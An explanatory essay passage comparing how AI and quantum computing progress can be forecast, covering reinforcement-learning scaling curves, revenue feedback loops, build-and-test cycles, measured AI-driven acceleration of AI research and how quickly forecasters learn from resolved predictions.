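Since late 2024, developers have relied more on two ways of using computation that the 2022 formula does not cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The other is letting the model work longer on each answer.

Reinforcement learning seems to have its own scaling patterns. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods. As computation increased, success rates followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling. With a stable method, the researchers could predict the later results of a 100,000-hour run from the earlier ones. But the ceiling depended on the method, and some methods that looked best with little computation had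 lower ceilings. A developer who extrapolates one curve therefore estimates the limit of that method, which a better method may exceed.

Extra computation at answer time helps most when the results can be checked. DeepSeek's Putnam result came from a model that was trained to grade proofs as well as write them and that used a great deal of computation on each problem. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 300 independent attempts will include a correct answer 95% of the time. This is much more valuable for proofs that a computer can verify than for business plans, where somebody still has to pick out the good one.

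### From loss to capability

Customers pay for what a model can do, and the formula doesn't specify what a model with a loss of 1.8 can do. Part of the difficulty is that errors compound. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. A gradual improvement in accuracy per step therefore looks like a sudden jump in the share of tasks completed, much as a small improvement in gates can take a logical qubit across the threshold.

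The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted the model's success rate on a set of coding problems, but warned that other abilities remained hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues examined wider evidence and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

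There is also a gap between benchmark results and finished work. In the software example from the previous section, developers saved far more code than they turned into finished projects. The target is clearer in quantum computing, at least for code-breaking, because Gidney's design specifies a machine that would be good enough. No one has a comparable specification for an AI that could run a company or replace a research team.

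### Whether scaling laws make AI forecasts more trustworthy

The case for trusting AI forecasts more than quantum ones is that developers have tested AI scaling laws more thoroughly. They have measured loss over many orders of magnitude of computation and made successful predictions before training finished. Google's quantum projection extrapolates from an error suppression factor measured at three code distances, and the machine needed to test it doesn't exist. A forecast of next year's language model loss, for a known training method and budget, deserves more confidence than a forecast of a distance-27 logical qubit's error rate.

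But few people ask for forecasts of loss, and scaling laws did little to make the forecasts in the previous section more accurate. Steinhardt's forecasters expected progress on the MATH benchmark about three years later than it came, even though Kaplan's paper had come out the year before their forecast. Google's Minerva beat that forecast partly because it had extra training on mathematical text and gave the most common of many answers. A curve of loss against model size doesn't capture either technique. Cotra's forecast also used scaling laws, and its largest known error was in the rate at which algorithms improve, which a law fitted to one training method leaves out. METR's trend has been more accurate, but it is based on direct measurements of task performance and doesn't use scaling laws.

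Physical limits also restrict how far developers can follow the curve. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla, co-author of the quantum extrapolation, and colleagues at Epoch AI judged that a training run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips. Data may run short as well. Scaling Chinchilla up 10,000-fold, with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, would take 140 trillion tokens and, according to the formula, lower its loss from 1.94 to about 1.75. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning and machine-written data may get around the shortage, but forecasters would then be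 relying on newer curves with a shorter record.

The factors that scaling laws leave out have tended to push dates in opposite directions in the two fields. Correlated errors and slow logical operations delay a quantum computer beyond what the suppression formula implies. New training methods have so far made AI capabilities arrive earlier than the loss curve would suggest, though a shortage of power or data could reverse that. A forecaster can therefore use scaling laws to narrow the range for a model's loss, but should allow for any particular capability arriving much earlier or later than expected.

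## Feedback loops in the two fields

Scaling curves relate performance to size, but they don't show when anyone will build the larger machine or model. The timing depends partly on whether earlier progress speeds up later progress, by bringing in money or making research faster. Forecasters have a feedback loop too, because they can use each resolved prediction to improve the next one.

### Sales that pay for research

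The National Academies committee argued that ordinary computer chips improved for decades through a "virtuous cycle". Better chips sold well, and the sales paid for research and attracted skilled people, who made better chips. In 2018, the committee saw no such cycle in quantum computing and called investment in the field "largely speculative".

The committee thought a cycle could begin if someone found a commercial use for small, noisy machines. But the first useful machine might need orders of magnitude more qubits than anyone expected to build soon. Governments might then have to support the field, and if funding ran out, researchers would leave and the field's bad reputation could hold it back for years. The committee expected the critical period to begin around the early 2020s, when existing funding would come up for renewal.

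That period passed without a commercially useful application, yet funding grew. PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in September 2025, and IonQ raised $2 billion a month later. Sales are still small. McKinsey estimated that quantum computing companies earned $650 million to $750 million in 2024 and expected them to pass $1 billion in 2025. IonQ's revenue tripled to about $130 million in 2025, partly because it had bought other companies, including a satellite operator. In February 2026, IonQ forecast revenue of $225 million to $245 million for the year.

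AI companies have far more customers than quantum computing companies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts leading AI companies' revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. The companies spend much of this money on computing power for their next models.

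AI companies still depend on investors, but less than quantum companies do. The $30 billion Anthropic raised in February 2026 was about two years' revenue at its rate at the time. The $2 billion IonQ raised was about twelve years' revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. A loss of investor confidence would therefore hurt quantum companies more, because their sales could replace little of the lost investment.

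Suppose a quantum milestone is ten years away with steady funding, and each year there is a 5% chance of a funding collapse that delays it by five years. The chance of at least one collapse in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The median is still ten years, but the average is at least two years later. A quantum forecast should allow for these delays even if the engineering is going well.

The feedback loop in which AI revenue pays for more computing power could weaken too. Two more years of eightfold annual growth would multiply revenue by 64, which is hard to imagine. Money also can't always buy computing power quickly. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) describes Google's $185 billion bet on AI, but the company's chief executive still expected to be short of capacity throughout 2026.

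Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If task length doubled every seven months, going from 16-hour to 160-hour tasks would take just under two years. If computing power grew half as fast, it would take nearly four. They assume that better algorithms also come from spending on computing power, which rules out the possibility that AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips.

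### Time to build and test

To change a superconducting quantum chip, engineers have to draw a new layout, manufacture the chip, wire it up, cool it to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, and calibrate every qubit. IBM said in November 2025 that moving to a more advanced factory had at least halved the time needed to build each processor, but a year still passed between the first Nighthawk and the announcement of its third version. Improvements that don't require a new chip can come faster. For example, a better decoder lowered the logical error rate on Google's Willow.

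AI researchers can train a small model in hours or days and test it within hours, but large models take months. According to FutureSearch, Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed in July 2026 that it had begun training Gemini 4. Google released the first version on 13 October. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three more versions followed by 18 November. These versions belong to one family and their development presumably overlapped, so the short gaps between releases don't show that Google can develop a model in under two weeks.

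Failures cause less delay when the design and testing cycle is short. Suppose a milestone requires three successful rounds, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success. Reaching it will take five attempts on average (3/0.6). If each attempt takes a year, a three-year plan slips by an average of two years. With the same failure rate but two-month attempts, a six-month plan slips by an average of four months. The standard deviation is about 1.8 attempts, which is nearly two years for the slow cycle and less than four months for the fast one.

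A forecaster should therefore widen the range of dates for a quantum chip by whole cycles, especially if the plan doesn't allow for a failed cycle. AI forecasts can be narrower when small experiments are enough to settle the question. But the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat often, so a milestone that depends on one needs a wider range, more like that for a chip.

### AI that speeds up AI research

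AI companies now use their models to develop the next ones, but they disagree about how much difference this makes. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* added that Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

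Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains, though he didn't claim that the loop ran without people. According to Faisal, AI was helping to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs.

The two statements are partly compatible, because AI could do much of the work while progress stayed at its old pace if each improvement was also getting harder to find. But they give different reasons for Google's recent success, and neither includes an estimate of how much slower progress would have been without AI. A chief executive has reason to emphasise self-improvement in an interview, while a company might prefer to report no acceleration in a safety document because finding acceleration could require stronger precautions.

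The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with well-defined answers about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

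METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7, since 80% of the total increase of 0.9 is 0.72. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure.

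The acceleration is also hard to check from released models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve two to three times as fast when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The acceleration coincided with more reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration.

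Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up AI research. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking more objective measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, which should rise if AI is replacing researchers' work.

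Results outside the companies are mixed too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery around January 2026. It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but it found no dramatic change for optimisations, which are better solutions to problems that already have good ones. Much of AI research is optimisation of this kind. METR counted only public discoveries, so it could have missed any that AI companies kept private.

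### Whether experiments limit the loop

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a 2025 expert workshop, describes two opposing views. Some observers expect AI research to become fully automated, perhaps causing a rapid acceleration. Others see AI as an extension of the software tools that researchers already use.

The sceptics' main argument is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested, and writing more code wouldn't shorten the wait.

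Economists describe such limits with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) used two of these to estimate what extra code is worth to a researcher. For example, suppose code counts for 30% of the value of research and everything else for 70%, and the amount of code rises eightfold, as it did per engineer at Anthropic. If code can partly replace other work, a standard formula gives:

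8^0.3 × 1^0.7 ≈ 1.9

If code and other work depend more heavily on each other, a second formula gives:

1/(0.3/8 + 0.7/1) ≈ 1.4

In the second case, even unlimited code would raise output to only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times its original level. Likewise, if experiments are hard to replace, a huge supply of AI labour has only a modest effect.

AI could get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (2026) with eight open-ended problems resembling current AI research. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. Models designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. A model got a multiplier of 2 if it reached the baseline score with half as much computation, counting only experiments run one after another.

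Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so a year of growth at this pace could raise the multiplier anywhere from fivefold to 130-fold.

This is direct evidence that useful experimentation can increase even when the number of chips is fixed. If experiments count for half of research and can partly replace other work, a multiplier of 2.3 raises output about 1.5-fold. But the models were given a fixed problem and didn't have to decide what was worth studying. Some questions also require a full-sized training run, however well someone chooses the smaller runs.

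*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against a limit in the near future, though Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It is weak evidence about the next ten years, because a company can run short of chips after it has automated the work that used to slow it down.

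### How a small difference becomes a large one

A simple equation shows why the strength of the loop is so important. Let A be a measure of AI capability, and suppose it grows according to

growth rate of A = g × A^ε

where g is the starting growth rate and ε is the net feedback. A better AI speeds up research, which raises ε, but further improvements become harder to find, which lowers it. If the two effects cancel, ε is zero and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If ε is positive, the growth rate keeps rising, and if it is negative, the growth rate falls.

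The table starts with A = 1 and a growth rate that would double A every year if it stayed constant.

| Net feedback ε | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.7 | 20 | 190 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| +0.1 | 4.4 | 70 | 135,000 |

After two years, the three cases differ by less than the uncertainty in most measures of AI capability, but after ten years the highest is about 700 times the lowest. If ε is +0.1, the equation gives infinite capability after 14.4 years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but it could be extremely fast until then.

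Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that doesn't show ε is positive. A company that gives all its researchers a useful tool might double its pace once and then continue at the new rate. A feedback loop would make the pace rise again as the models improved, so the next measurement matters more than the size of the first jump. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

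It is better to forecast with several possible growth rates than with one. Suppose a milestone is eight years away at the recent pace. A foraster might give a 40% chance that the pace continues and the milestone arrives in eight years, a 35% chance that the pace doubles and it arrives in four, and a 25% chance that the pace halves, because money or chips run short, and it arrives in sixteen. Allowing for the feedback loop in this way barely changes the average wait, which is now 8.6 years, but it widens the range to between four and sixteen years.

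Quantum computers don't yet speed up quantum research in a comparable way. But AI can speed up quantum research, as in the contest that shrank the circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. Forecasts of when quantum computers will break codes should therefore put some extra probability on early dates, though AI can't remove the need to manufacture and test the hardware.

### How often forecasters learn the answer

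The sample of quantum predictions scored earlier contains 23 results since 2002, or about one a year. The sample is incomplete, but it gives an idea of how slowly feedback arrives. A forecaster who keeps giving 80% to events that really have a 60% chance would get about 12 of 20 independent predictions right, instead of the expected 16. A well-calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so the overconfidence would be fairly clear. At one result a year, collecting those 20 results would take two decades.

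AI forecasters can get 20 results in a year because companies often release models and benchmark scores. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch put the chance that Gemini 4 would be generally available by the end of 2027 at about 90%. Google released it that October, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.01. But predicting that a company will release a model it is already training is much easier than predicting what AI will be able to do in 2040.

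There is some evidence that forecasting skill doesn't transfer well between subjects. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 had earned their reputations on other subjects, where they got plenty of feedback. They knew how to turn evidence into probabilities, but not how fast AI would improve. Someone who learned from that underestimate to expect earlier dates everywhere would have been too optimistic about robotaxis.

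Fast feedback may also become harder to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI was progressing faster than the tests used to measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the abilities most relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When a test is too easy to distinguish between the best models, forecasters stop learning from it just as predicting those models becomes more important.

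The most useful questions may be hard to define, too. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), researchers worked with experts to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress, but some participants still seem to have understood it differently. The assessment of Anthropic shows the same difficulty, because a question about whether progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times would resolve yes if it covered only Anthropic's models but no if it covered all developers' models.

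Even so, some short-term results bear on distant events. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate was well above that, so within a year Greenblatt had evidence about how strong the feedback loop was, although Anthropic might not be typical.

Forecasters can get more of this kind of feedback by asking questions whose answers would change their view of the distant event. Someone might put the chance of fully automated AI research by 2030 at 60% if Anthropic's pace rises again in 2027, and at 20% if it doesn't. Most benchmark results would barely change that estimate. In quantum computing, finding out whether IBM's Kookaburra works as a logical module would similarly change a forecast of whether the company will meet its 2029 target.

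A good record on questions like these is a reason to trust a forecaster's next answer and, to a lesser extent, the direction of their long-range view. It doesn't justify narrowing the range around a date ten or twenty years away, because no forecaster in either field has had enough forecasts of that length resolve to show that their ranges are the right width.
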